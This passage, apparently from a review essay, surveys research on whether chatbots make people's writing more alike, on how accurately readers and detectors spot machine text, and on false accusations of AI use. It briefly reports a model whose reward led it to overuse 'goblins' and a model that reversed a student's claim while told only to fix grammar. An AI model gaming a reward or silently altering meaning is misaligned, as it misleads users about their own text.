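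We can't tell from these results whether unaided writing also changed, because the collections include texts that models wrote. One check would be to remove every text the AI detector flagged and see whether the rest had still become more alike.

Kosch and colleagues say their findings contradict this study, but the two are compatible. In Sourati and colleagues' data, the complexity measures rose on average while their variance fell. Texts can have richer vocabularies on average and still differ less from one another in that richness.

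### The same texts, rewritten

To separate the models' effect from other causes, Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 arXiv abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT and asked three models to rephrase them or improve their grammar. The table shows how the variance in the texts' complexity changed.

| Model and request | arXiv abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
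| Gemini Pro, improve grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, improve grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B, rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3 70B, improve grammar | +23% | −24% |

Ten of the 12 changes are statistically significant falls. The paper's headline range of 21% to 50% covers most of them, but it leaves out a significant fall of 18% and the one increase. Since the original texts were the same in every comparison, the rewriting must have caused the changes. But all three models are now old, and no writer had a chance to reject their rewrites.

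In the second study, Sourati and colleagues tested whether rewriting a text hides its writer's traits, such as age, gender and personality. They trained classifiers to predict these traits from original texts, including speeches by 710 members of the US Congress and essays by 2,348 students, and then applied the classifiers to rewritten versions. The classifiers' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.05 to 0.09, depending on the trait.

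The classifiers had only a modest advantage over guessing to begin with, so even a small drop in score removed a substantial share of it. For gender, the score fell from 0.694 to 0.623 after rewriting, while guessing would have scored 0.495. Rewriting therefore removed about 36% of the advantage for gender, compared with about 85% for age and between 39% and 52% for the other four traits.

The rewritten texts may still contain some of the information about their authors. Rewriting shifted many texts in the same direction, so the classifiers labelled more authors as older and more Republicans as Democrats. A classifier trained only on unedited text may misclassify such texts even if they still differ from one another. Training new classifiers on the rewritten texts would show how much of the information is gone.

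The third study examines individual links between words and traits. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the research, lists the link between pronouns and extraversion among those that models weakened. The correlation was 0.064 in the original texts and 0.055 in the rewritten ones. Sourati and colleagues treat the link as lost because it was no longer statistically significant, but it had hardly changed. Other links weakened substantially. Women in Congress used more negative-emotion words than men, and the gap fell from 0.25 standard deviations in the original speeches to 0.09 in the rewritten ones. The link between such words and neuroticism remained intact.

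### Writing with a model

Experiments with people come closer to ordinary use. In an early one, Padmakumar and He (2024) had people write argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) reports that essays by different people were more alike in both wording and content when written with InstructGPT. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's output.

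*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to have access to GPT-4o-mini, which they could use as much or as little as they liked. Of these 55, 28 were light users, who had the model write less than 40% of their essay or none of it, and the other 27 relied on it more heavily. When the researchers mapped the essays by meaning, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster in an area that contained no unaided essays. The light users' essays were spread out much like the unaided ones. The proportion of neutral essays was 69% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone.

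Models seem to homogenise writing only when people take a lot of text from them, but the trial can't establish this. Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People without strong views about money may have been more likely both to rely on the model and to stay neutral. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but people who barely used the model would dilute any effect.

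The researchers' other test, in which models edited people's drafts, avoids this problem. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had drafted in 2021 and revised after comments from an expert. Three newer models received the same drafts and comments. The students made small revisions that changed the meaning of their essays in different directions, while the models made larger ones that moved the essays in a common direction. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

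The two teams disagree about whether models preserve meaning. Sourati and colleagues found that 87% of rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to the original, and concluded that the content survived. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* describes a case in which a student wrote of self-driving cars that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", and Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". Embedding scores mostly reflect a text's subject, so reversing a claim may hardly lower them.

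### Does the request matter?

Inoshita and colleagues tested whether the wording of the request changes the effect. They had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays on two topics, once with each of three prompts, and write another 1,375 essays from scratch. With the originals, this made 6,875 texts. GPT-5 graded every text on scales of 1 to 5 for structure and 1 to 6 for overall quality. Average quality rose from 2.7 to between 4.2 and 4.7. The table shows how the variance of the other scores changed.

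| Feature | "Please improve" | Strengthen the argument and add counterarguments | Rewrite "in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connections | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The large fall in the first row came mostly from improving weak essays. With the simplest request, the third of essays with the weakest logical connections rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07, while the strongest third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. A teacher might welcome that result, but the essays would no longer show which students could connect their ideas unaided. The originality scores are more worrying, because those of the 34 most original essays fell from 2.86 to 2.05.

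The second prompt nearly doubled the variance in depth of argument, and Inoshita and colleagues conclude from this that a specific request can turn homogenisation into diversification. But a wider spread of scores doesn't mean the essays have less in common. The prompt told the model to add counterarguments and rebuttals to every essay, which could easily make them more alike in structure. The experiment also didn't include students, who could have rejected the model's changes or asked for several more rounds of them.

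### Editing a model's draft

Many people instead edit a draft that a model has written. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking 81 people to write things in which a personal voice matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. The participants wrote some pieces alone. For others, they listed details to include, received a draft of about 150 words from the model o4-mini, and edited it for at least two minutes to make it sound like them.

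Baumler and colleagues compared the texts using embeddings trained to place texts by the same author close together. The effect sizes below are differences measured in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

| Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Editing made the drafts more like the participant's own writing | 0.55 |
| Editing made the drafts less like the model's writing | 0.41 |
| Edited drafts were still closer to the model's style than to the participant's own | 1.43 |
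| Different people's edited drafts were more alike than their unaided texts | 1.42 |
| Different people's edited drafts were less alike than the unedited drafts | 0.69 |

Editing therefore restored some individuality, but much less than the model's draft had removed. Participants' edited drafts were closer in style to one another than to the participants' own unaided writing (g = 1.14).

The comparison with people's own writing probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Participants did different tasks alone and with the model, so the researchers might have compared someone's edited wedding vows with their unaided apology. The details were also invented, and nobody was going to receive the letters. People might edit more carefully if they were about to read the vows aloud.

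### Do writers notice?

The participants in Baumler and colleagues' study didn't seem to notice the traces of the model's style in their edited drafts. They rated these drafts just as representative of their own style as the texts they had written alone (g = 0.01). Their ratings of how much a text sounded like them correlated only weakly (0.24) with the embedding measure.

In the trial with essays about money, by contrast, heavy users noticed a difference. Compared with people who had written alone, they rated their essays as much less in their own voice (by about 1.4 standard deviations) and as less creative (by about 0.5). But they were just as satisfied with the result, so noticing the difference might not have led them to work differently.

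The task may explain the contrast, because Baumler and colleagues had asked participants to make the draft sound like them. Participants rated the drafts as closer to their own style after editing. They removed em dashes and changed "assistance" to "help" and "cozy" to "comfortable". Such changes may be enough to make a text feel like one's own, even when less familiar features of the model's style remain. Some participants even added clichés, such as "She will forever be a part of our lives."

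Baumler and colleagues also suggest that the embeddings may pick up features that people don't consider part of their style. In that case the participants were right about how well the texts represented them, even though those texts were more alike than the ones they had written alone. Asked how they would prefer to do this kind of writing in future, 58 of the 81 participants chose to edit a model's draft, 20 to write alone, and three to use the draft as it was.

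## When would shared use of one model make a population's language converge?

The experiments on writing with a model measured texts that people had just produced, but many people will use the same few chatbots for years. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) works out mathematically where a population's language would settle after many rounds of such use. The theory can't predict how alike people will become, because nobody has measured the quantities in it. It is still useful because it separates two easily confused factors, how strongly people conform to a model's style and whether developers retrain the model on what those people write.

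### One model that never changes

The theory treats a writer's style as a list of probabilities, one for each of a set of features such as words or sentence patterns. A model's house style is another list of the same kind. Each writer has a preferred style, which never changes, and a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1 for the strength of the pull to conform. A writer with a λ of 0 ignores the model, and one with a λ of 1 copies it completely. In each round, writers move part of the way towards a mixture of the two styles, and they eventually settle there:

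settled style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

Suppose Ana and Ben often have to choose between "crucial" and "important". Without a model, Ana would choose "crucial" at a rate of 0.8 and Ben at a rate of 0.2. They both use a model that chooses it at a rate of 0.9, and both have a λ of 0.6.

- Ana settles at 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.86.
- Ben settles at 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62.

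The gap between Ana and Ben falls from 0.6 to 0.24. Ana hardly changes because she already wrote much like the model, so Ben makes nearly all of the adjustment. If he moves a quarter of the remaining distance in each round, he reaches 0.52 after five rounds and 0.60 after ten. Smaller steps would delay the result but not change it. Two writers who conform equally always keep 1 − λ of their original difference, so the difference disappears only if λ is 1.

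### Retraining on users' writing

Developers may train later versions of a model on text that people wrote with the help of earlier ones. In this theory, doing so does not make everyone's language progressively narrower.

Suppose the developers retrain the model on equal amounts of Ana's and Ben's writing. Their settled rates of 0.86 and 0.62 average 0.74, so the new version uses "crucial" less than the old one did. Ana and Ben then use it less too, which lowers the next version's rate to about 0.64. With repeated retraining, the model ends up at 0.5, the average of their preferences, while Ana settles at 0.62 and Ben at 0.38. Retraining lowers both their rates, but the gap between them is still 0.24 because it depends on how strongly they conform to the model.

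Retraining also completely removes the model's original bias towards "crucial", because all the new training text comes from people who still have preferences of their own. OpenAI's model came to mention goblins more often under different conditions. A reward, of a kind the theory doesn't include, had favoured the creatures, and the company then reused the model's own answers as examples.

The two gaps are equal only because Ana and Ben conform equally. If Ana's λ were 0.9 and Ben's stayed at 0.6, they would settle 0.27 apart with the fixed model and only 0.10 apart with the retrained one. The norm would move to 0.32, close to Ben's preference, because the training text would reflect his preference more than Ana's. People who resist a model's style would therefore influence its later versions more than people who adopt it.

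Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers whose λ varied at random between 0 and 1, and retraining left less variety than a fixed model. The writers' preferences and the model's style were also random values on ten abstract features, so the simulations confirm how the equations behave but can't show how much variety real writers would lose.

### Personalised models

In the third case, each writer has a personal copy of the model. Developers retrain it partly on that writer's own text and partly on everyone's. If ρ (rho) is the share of the writer's own text in the retraining data, and all writers have the same λ, then:

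settled gap = original gap × (1 − λ) ÷ (1 − ρλ)

Ana and Ben, with λ still at 0.6, would settle as follows.

| Share of own text (ρ) | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Two thirds | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

They conform as strongly as before, but the model each conforms to has moved towards them. With a share of two thirds, Ana's copy settles at a rate of 0.63 and Ben's at 0.37. When each copy learns only from its own user, conforming to it eventually stops drawing the user away from their own phrasing.

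Differences survive in all three cases as long as people have different preferences and give them some weight. Personalisation preserves more of the difference, but has little effect when conformity is nearly total. At a λ of 0.95, a share of two thirds would leave a gap of 0.08, compared with 0.03 for a shared model. A chatbot's personalisation settings may also do far less than retraining on the user's own prose.

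Every personal copy starts with the same style, so writers first converge on it and then drift apart as the copies change. In the simulations, variety was lowest after about five rounds. Researchers who followed people only through their first months with such a tool could mistake a temporary dip in variety for a permanent loss.

### Why writers might conform too much

So far λ has been a given. Thejaswi and colleagues next let writers choose it, for the case of a fixed model. Each writer weighs three things:

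- *b*, the reward for being close to the model's norm, such as clearer prose or easier approval from reviewers;
- *c*, the cost of departing from one's own preferred style;
- *θ* (theta), the value of sounding different from other writers.

When two writers differ, both benefit from the difference. If one moves towards the norm, the other becomes less distinctive too, even without changing how they write. Economists call such a side effect on other people an externality. A writer who conforms gains clarity and accepts being somewhat less distinctive, but has no reason to consider what everyone else loses.

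If all writers have the same *b*, *c* and *θ*, the theory gives simple formulas for the λ each writer would choose and the λ best for them as a group. If a formula's numerator is negative, λ is zero.

chosen λ = (*b* − *θ*) ÷ (*b* − *θ* + *c*)

best λ = (*b* − 2*θ*) ÷ (*b* − 2*θ* + *c*)

The extra *θ* in the second formula is the value that other people get from the writer's distinctiveness. If *b* is 2.5 and *c* and *θ* are both 1, writers choose a λ of 0.6, although they would all be better off with 0.33.

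| Reward for clarity | What writers choose | What would be best for them |
|---|---|---|
| *b* is at most *θ* | No conformity | No conformity |
| *b* is between *θ* and 2*θ* | Some conformity | No conformity |
| *b* is above 2*θ* | Some conformity | Less conformity |

The middle row is the bleakest. Everyone conforms for good reasons, and everyone would be better off if nobody did.

### The price of monoculture

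Thejaswi and colleagues measure the damage by the price of monoculture:

price of monoculture = variety at the best λ ÷ variety at the chosen λ

Variety is measured by squared distances between styles, so it is proportional to (1 − λ)², where 1 − λ is the share of their distinctiveness that writers keep. In the example, writers keep 0.4 when 0.67 would be best. Keeping 0.67 would produce (0.67 ÷ 0.4)², or about 2.8, times as much variety.

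The price can never exceed (1 + *θ* ÷ *c*)², but it can grow without bound as *θ* becomes much larger than *c*. For that to happen, people must care far more about differing from others than about keeping to their own preferred style, and the reward for clarity must still be large enough to make them conform. If *θ* is nine times *c* and *b* is twice *θ*, the price is 100.

A high price measures lost variety, not lost welfare. When *b* = 2, *θ* = 1 and *c* = 0.01, the price is about 10,000, yet the writers lose almost nothing overall because their gain in clarity exactly offsets the distinctiveness they take from one another. In the earlier example, where the price is 2.8, writers are better off than if nobody had conformed, though they get only about a third of the possible benefit.

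This makes it misleading to compare the unbounded price of monoculture with a better-known result about hiring. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that companies can each benefit from ranking applicants with the same accurate algorithm, yet do worse as a group than if each had used its own, less accurate recruiter. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proved that when companies choose for themselves, the total value of the people they hire is always at least half of the best possible total, provided the rankings are more often right than wrong about any two applicants. This bound limits lost welfare, which the price of monoculture doesn't measure.

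The externality also depends on a strong assumption, that every writer differs from the model in a completely separate direction. Ana and Ben differ from it in the same direction, since both use "crucial" less than the model does. Ana is closer to the model, so if she conformed fully, her rate would rise from 0.86 to 0.90 and the gap between her and Ben would widen from 0.24 to 0.28, which would make Ben more distinctive. Thejaswi and colleagues acknowledge that the externality can reverse in this way. The reversal may be common, since a tic is by definition something that most people use less than the model does. Separate directions also require more features than writers, which is hard to imagine for a chatbot with a billion users.

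The theory also leaves out readers. Thejaswi and colleagues point out that readers may value variety, in which case writers' excess conformity is greater than the formulas suggest. But readers also benefit from clear and familiar prose, which would make the excess smaller.

### How strong is the pull?

The answer depends on λ, and the evidence on it is indirect. Blevins found no consistent trend in how closely people matched ChatGPT's words over conversations of up to ten exchanges. Russian speakers matched its function words more as the conversation went on and Portuguese speakers matched them less, but most of the other changes looked like noise. These results concern immediate replies, whereas λ describes a lasting change of style.

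Yakura and colleagues' guessing game gives a rough estimate of λ. Their chatbot always used one synonym and never the other, so λ is approximately the difference in players' use of a word, which was 0.44 during the game and 0.35 after the three-minute break. The podcasts suggest a much smaller value, since a λ of about 0.01 would be enough to produce a 44% rise in "delve" if ChatGPT used the word 40 times as often as people did. Neither estimate is reliable, but they are so far apart that a single λ for a person's whole style looks unrealistic. People may readily adopt a chatbot's name for an object while picking up almost none of the verbs it overuses.

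The theory also rules out a λ below zero, which would describe someone who avoids a phrase because chatbots use it, as some people may have done with "delve". Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, looked for such people among 2,100 users of the chat platform Discord. They scored each text by how much better a recent model predicted it than a model trained only on text from before 2022. After ChatGPT's release, 370 users moved towards the newer style, while 442 kept their distance from it or moved away. The average score rose by 23% by mid-2023 and then fell by 18% from its peak, which would undo nearly all of the rise. But the study is observational, and people's writing drifts in both directions even without chatbots. The score could also rise because people were discussing topics that appeared only in the recent model's training data.

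A group can become more uniform even when most of its members want to be different. *Social conformity despite individual preferences for distinctiveness* (Smaldino and Epstein, 2015) models people who each want to be a certain number of standard deviations from the average. If everyone wants to be one standard deviation more informal than average, they all aim for the same point. As the group becomes more informal, its members bunch together, which shrinks the standard deviation and moves the target closer to the average. In a revised version of the model, variety lasts when people want different degrees of distinctiveness and also insist on some fixed distance from the average.

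Delay can have a similar effect. In the simulations of *The hipster effect* (2014), people who dislike the majority's choice but notice it late all switch to the alternative at about the same time. Writers who stop imitating a chatbot by reading the same list of AI tics and deleting the same words may be becoming more like one another.

### When preferences change, or steering takes effort

The most important assumption may be that preferences stay fixed. Suppose that after each round, Ana's and Ben's preferences move a tenth of the way towards what they now write. With a λ of 0.6, the gap between their preferences then shrinks towards zero by 6% a round, whether or not developers retrain the model. This matters most for learners, who are still forming their preferences and may be basing them on a model's prose.

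Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, are more pessimistic about retraining because they explain conformity differently. In their theory, people conform to save effort. Those with ordinary tastes accept the model's default answer, those with less ordinary tastes spend time steering the model, and those with very unusual tastes write without it. The people whose output differs most from their own taste are those whose tastes are only just ordinary enough for them to accept the default.

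Retraining narrows the range of preferences the model treats as likely, so people need more effort to steer it and more of them give up. In Thejaswi and colleagues' terms, λ rises from one version to the next. If everyone has to use the model and there is a limit to how unusual anyone's tastes are, all output becomes identical after a finite number of rounds. This doesn't happen if people can write without the model. As its output narrows, people with unusual tastes stop using it, and their unaided writing brings variety back into the training data. In Castro and colleagues' simulations, variety then rises and falls in cycles.

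A supply of human writing could have a similar steadying effect. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds mathematically that a fairly small amount of real data can stabilise repeated retraining, even when most of the training text comes from earlier models. In Thejaswi and colleagues' theory, fixed preferences have the same effect, so their retrained model collapses only if people conform completely.

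### More than one model

People can also choose between models, and some have a reason to avoid the one their rivals use. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) illustrates this with the word game Scattergories, in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. A player who knows that a rival is using ChatGPT does better with a different chatbot, even a slightly worse one. Raghavan proved that stronger competition makes answers more varied, though still less varied than would be best for the players as a group, and found the same pattern when language models played the game.

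This is a good reason to expect variety in advertising slogans or novels, where sounding like everyone else costs money, but not in thank-you emails, which nobody compares.

Choosing another model helps only as far as the models differ. If Ben switched to a rival that used "crucial" at a rate of 0.7, he would settle at 0.50, and the gap between him and Ana would be 0.36 instead of 0.24. If the rival also used it at 0.9, switching would not change his use of the word. Models from different companies are easy to tell apart, but they overuse many of the same words.

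## Is a recognisable style a fault, or does it have uses?

If many people's language converged on a chatbot's, they would lose some variety but gain other things, such as clearer prose. Critics think the loss would outweigh the gains. But they object to several things, and more varied phrasing would fix only some of them.

### The case against the style

Writing carries information about the writer. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which extroverts' essays contained more words about people and family, and they worry that polished text might hide early signs of Alzheimer's disease. A doctor can always ask a patient to write or talk unaided, but the loss of information is harder to avoid in ordinary letters and essays, because the reader often knows nothing else about the writer.

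Random variety would not restore this information. If a model chose at random to write "important" for one user and "crucial" for another, readers could learn nothing about either user from the difference. Grimmett reports in *AI may be making us think and write more alike* that the researchers want developers to draw on existing differences among people instead of adding random variation.

A shared style also reflects some people's English more than others'. Sourati and colleagues argue that models' default style is closest to that of highly educated, high-income Western men. Fortune reports a Cornell finding that AI may be making Indian writers' English sound more American. It also reports a Berkeley finding that ChatGPT favoured Standard American English and was more likely to produce caricatures when people wrote to it in other dialects. The reward models used in training may be partly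 responsible. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a paper on when variety in model output is desirable, cites evidence that reward models trained for safety penalise African American English. A model could vary its phrasing and still write only one kind of English, so this problem needs a separate remedy.

The linguist Colin Gorrie, in Dead Language Society's *Leave the em-dash alone*, argues that AI prose is exhausting because it gives every sentence the same emphasis, even those with little content. Gorrie would use one plain sentence to say that learning a language takes a long time, while his imitation of a chatbot uses four, full of contrasts and slogans. This would be bad writing even if only one person used the model. But readers who see only a little of the style may enjoy it. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites a study in which readers rated AI poems above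 human ones for rhythm and beauty, and mostly failed to tell which were which.

The last objection is to the influence of a few companies. Ezequiel Lopez-Lopez, one of the researchers behind the podcast study, told Worldcrunch that this troubles him more than the change in language. His colleague Hiromu Yakura added that a hostile institution could manipulate a model's language. Sourati and colleagues compare the danger to Newspeak, the official language in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which removes words so that people can't express forbidden thoughts.

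The goblins in OpenAI's models show that a company can change the vocabulary of a very widely used product without meaning to. But replacing "explore" with "delve" doesn't stop anyone from having a thought. Experiments on opinions are better evidence for this fear. Sourati and colleagues cite some in which people wrote with the help of a model that favoured or opposed social media, and their views then moved in the same direction. A company could influence opinions this way whatever style its model wrote in.

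### What people gain

Shared conventions save readers effort. Someone who opens a recipe knows where to find the ingredients, and someone who reads a standard spelling doesn't have to sound it out. This is a good defence of a chatbot's orderly layout and standard grammar, but not of verbal tics such as "a testament to the power of community", which don't help anyone to find or understand anything.

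The gain is clearer for people who write in a second language. ChatGPT uses the word "delve" especially often, and Yakura told Worldcrunch that he learned the word from it. He now finds it useful and says it about once a week.

Polished prose may be worth less to such writers once everyone has it. The linguist Tom Juzek told the Reuters Institute that people used to be too quick to take good form as a sign of good content, and that ChatGPT has broken that link. Writers who no longer lose credit for their grammar may now lose it for sounding like a machine. Sarkar (2025), in *AI Could Have Written This*, calls that phrase a "classist slur" that people use to disparage others' work.

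### What earlier technologies did to language

Gorrie compares the present quarrel to a dispute that followed the arrival of printing in England in 1476. Scholars filled their books with words borrowed from Latin, such as "educate" and "celebrate", and critics mocked these as "inkhorn terms", after the horn that held a scholar's ink. Some purists coined English replacements. Sir John Cheke offered "gainrising" for "resurrection", although English speakers had been saying "resurrection" for more than two hundred years. The purists lost, and many of the borrowed words proved useful and stayed, though others, such as "latration" for the barking of a dog, disappeared.

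Gorrie's comparison of language models with the inkhorn writers is a reason to expect that people will keep the useful part of a chatbot's vocabulary and drop the rest, as many seem to have dropped "delve". Gorrie dislikes AI prose, but he defends em dashes and rhetorical contrasts against readers who treat them as proof of AI. He also grants that the parallel is imperfect, because the inkhorn writers added new words to English, while the models overuse old devices.

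Other changes did reduce variety permanently. Webb-Davies points out in *The Tower of B[A.I.]bel is a Flawed Building* that over the last 150 years compulsory schooling has taught whole populations to write one variety of English, the one that people in power used. Spelling once varied so much that Shakespeare's name had several forms. Anthropology News traces rules such as the ban on ending a sentence with a preposition to 18th-century grammarians who wanted English to behave like Latin. Hardly anyone misses variable spelling, but people who grow up hearing that "ain't" is not a word have more reason to complain.

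Two linguists have played down fears that technology will make English more uniform. Erin Carrie, writing before ChatGPT existed, called reports that voice assistants would kill off regional accents "another apocalyptic story about language" (Carrie, in *Voice-activated AI makes local speech patterns even more important*). David Crystal told Khaleej Times that the internet had added new styles to English, as broadcasting did with sports commentary, and had barely changed its grammar since 1990. According to Bridge's *The Future of English*, he expects English to keep diversifying. He notes that learners who use AI now see a car's "trunk" mentioned more often than its "boot", because the main AI companies are American, but he thinks this could change as other countries build their own models.

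Karolina Rudnicka, discussing how a chatbot's house style affects its users, told the Reuters Institute that AI is probably speeding up changes already under way. She compared these changes to the arrival of mass literacy in the 19th century. That comparison gives some cause for concern, because schooling reduced variety in language. Juzek agreed about the acceleration and said he shares the worry about homogenisation, but that there was no evidence of it yet.

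### One source, many private conversations

The survival of regional accents when a few stations broadcast to whole countries is weak evidence about how chatbots will affect language. A common explanation among linguists for why accents survived is that people adjust their speech to those they talk with, and people talk with chatbots but not with televisions. Blevins found that people match ChatGPT's words about as closely as they match one another's. Voice assistants are a closer precedent, and Worldcrunch's interviewer reminded Yakura that Siri hadn't turned everyone into little dictators, as some researchers had feared. He replied that people have full conversations with ChatGPT, on every subject, and share their feelings with it.

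A chatbot also writes on its users' behalf. Sourati and colleagues argue that schools and books can make people more alike, but readers and pupils have to absorb what they learn and adapt it to their own purposes. A user can send a chatbot's sentences without absorbing anything. Letter-writing manuals also offered ready-made sentences, but they couldn't produce a fresh reply to every message.

The style is harder to notice because chats are private. If a newspaper repeats a pet phrase, all its readers see it and can laugh at it together. A million chatbot users can each receive the same phrase in a different answer, and it will look fresh to each of them. "Delve" became notorious after researchers counted words in public abstracts, but nobody outside the companies can do the same for private chats.

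Two other differences make chatbots less worrying than print or broadcasting. A company can remove a verbal tic from its next model, whereas printers couldn't remove a fashion in writing from books people already owned. ChatGPT also repeats its users' nouns far more than they repeat ChatGPT's, while television never adopted its viewers' vocabulary.

The Blog of the APA (2025) describes another new development, a feedback loop in which people pick up a model's phrases and write them into the text that trains the next model. Whether this loop would narrow language depends on how far people keep their own preferences. We can't answer this from history, because no earlier technology learned from its readers in this way.

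### Can readers use the style to spot machine text?

A style can be recognisable without being uniform. If a model put the same odd word into every text and varied everything else, readers would recognise its writing at once, even though its texts would have little else in common. Conversely, a model that always used the most ordinary human phrasing would produce very uniform text that nobody could recognise as the model's.

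A recognisable style can help readers who want to know whether a person wrote a product review or a letter of condolence. Few people who use a chatbot for such writing say so, and they have a reason not to. Dibia cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which admitting to AI use reduced trust.

How well the cue works depends on the reader. Dibia also summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people identified AI-written self-descriptions 50% to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%, but the texts came from GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. Experienced users do much better. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that they detect AI text accurately, and its guide to the signs includes the overuse of words like "delve" and "tapestry".

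People can learn to recognise machine-written text. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes an experiment in which 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and had to say which was written by a human and which by a machine. They began with wrong ideas about AI style, such as how rigid it would be, and improved when they were told after each answer whether they were right. The task was easier than real life, where a reader usually has only one text and gets no feedback.

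If models varied their phrasing more, ordinary readers would probably be the first to lose this cue, because they rely on a few well-known tics. Programs trained to detect model text would lose less, since they combine hundreds of small differences, and one could tell human stories from model stories by plot alone. Anyone who wants to deceive can also easily delete "tapestry" and the em dashes, so readers who watch for them mostly catch people who were careless or had nothing to hide.

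A watermark would make machine text detectable however varied its style. The software would nudge the model's word choices into a hidden statistical pattern that a program could check. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, write that watermarking could be much more accurate than current detectors, but that OpenAI has held back from using it for fear of stigmatising people who depend on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native speakers. The same concern applies to any reliable sign of machine text, including a house style.

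### Wrong suspicions

For *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues asked 74 school and university students in Vermont what makes writing seem AI-generated. Over 90% thought they could recognise it at least sometimes, but they disagreed about the signs. Some listed flowery words and long sentences, while others listed plain words and short sentences. Some saw errors as a sign of AI, and others saw a lack of errors as one. One student described AI writing as having both extremely formal grammar and many grammatical errors.

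The researchers also collected 11,882 cases of Wikipedia editors tagging a page as AI-generated. Students most consistently associated AI with neutrality and a lack of emotion, whereas editors complained of enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people flag whatever seems out of place. Students expect a friend to have opinions, but editors don't want them in an encyclopedia.

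Both groups could be right about the texts they see. A chatbot may well write bland messages and gushing encyclopedia articles, and the study didn't check whether any of the flagged texts came from a machine. The students were not a representative sample, and three editors placed about 70% of the tags. But the findings show how easily "this sounds like AI" can turn into "this isn't how you should write here". In an invented exchange about ghosting, some students read the remark "this feels very chatgpt" as a way of dismissing the other person rather than as a comment on the text.

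Book reviewers use the accusation in a similar way. Dibia examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of bestselling books on Amazon and found suspicions of AI authorship in 4.4%. Sometimes several reviewers of the same book independently cited concrete evidence, such as leftover ChatGPT responses or an author who didn't seem to exist. In other reviews, "AI-generated" just meant that the book was formulaic. The share was 35% for books about generative AI, but that is only 13 of 37 reviews, and people who have just read about generative AI may be quicker to suspect it.

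False accusations of using AI may fall on people who naturally write in a formal or regular way. Chambers and Kelley describe an autistic professor accused of using AI to write emails, and an autistic student who thought her "formulaic" prose had led to a false accusation. To test the pattern, they ran 59,947 Reddit posts through a detector, which flagged 1.9% of the posts from autism forums and 1.5% of those from comparable general forums. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

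This is weak evidence about the chatbot style. OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise GPT-2, long before ChatGPT existed. The researchers also had to infer from the forum who was likely to be autistic. Posts from autism forums were no more predictable than the others, so predictability, the usual explanation for false alarms, doesn't explain the result.

Software has improved a great deal since then. A school that checked 1,000 honest essays with a false-alarm rate of 1.9% would accuse 19 students. At the rate Desai and colleagues found for Gemini 4 Carbon, checking 10,000 honest essays would lead to about one accusation. But better software doesn't help people whose accuser went by instinct. In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often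 as white and Latino teenagers.

Fear of being suspected of using AI also changes how people write. Gorrie, who had used em dashes since 2008, deleted them from a draft about Shakespeare and later put them all back. He quotes a professional writer who admitted to "deliberately choosing a less elegant sentence structure" for the same reason, and has heard of people who leave typing errors in their work to prove they wrote it. The philosopher Zina Ward, who studies the words that AI overuses with Juzek, now replaces "delve" whenever she writes it, according to The Star's *How can you tell if something’s been written by ChatGPT?* (2025).

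A house style can narrow people's language even if nobody imitates it, by making them give up words and punctuation they would otherwise use. Sourati told Grimmett that he would feel pressure to write like the people around him if they had all adopted the model's style. Writers who give up words feel pressure to avoid that style instead, and both kinds of pressure leave people with fewer choices. Models that spread their preferences over more words would relieve the pressure to avoid their style, since no single device would mark a text as AI-written.

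### A story, a medical instruction and a language lesson

Whether variety is desirable depends on the task. Dhingra sorts tasks by what people want from them and labels each result with a word from the paper's title. Variety is desirable in creative work ("magic") but not in answers to factual questions ("madness"). Sameness is desirable when a model has to refuse dangerous requests reliably ("heaven") but harmful when it erases the differences between groups of people ("sin").

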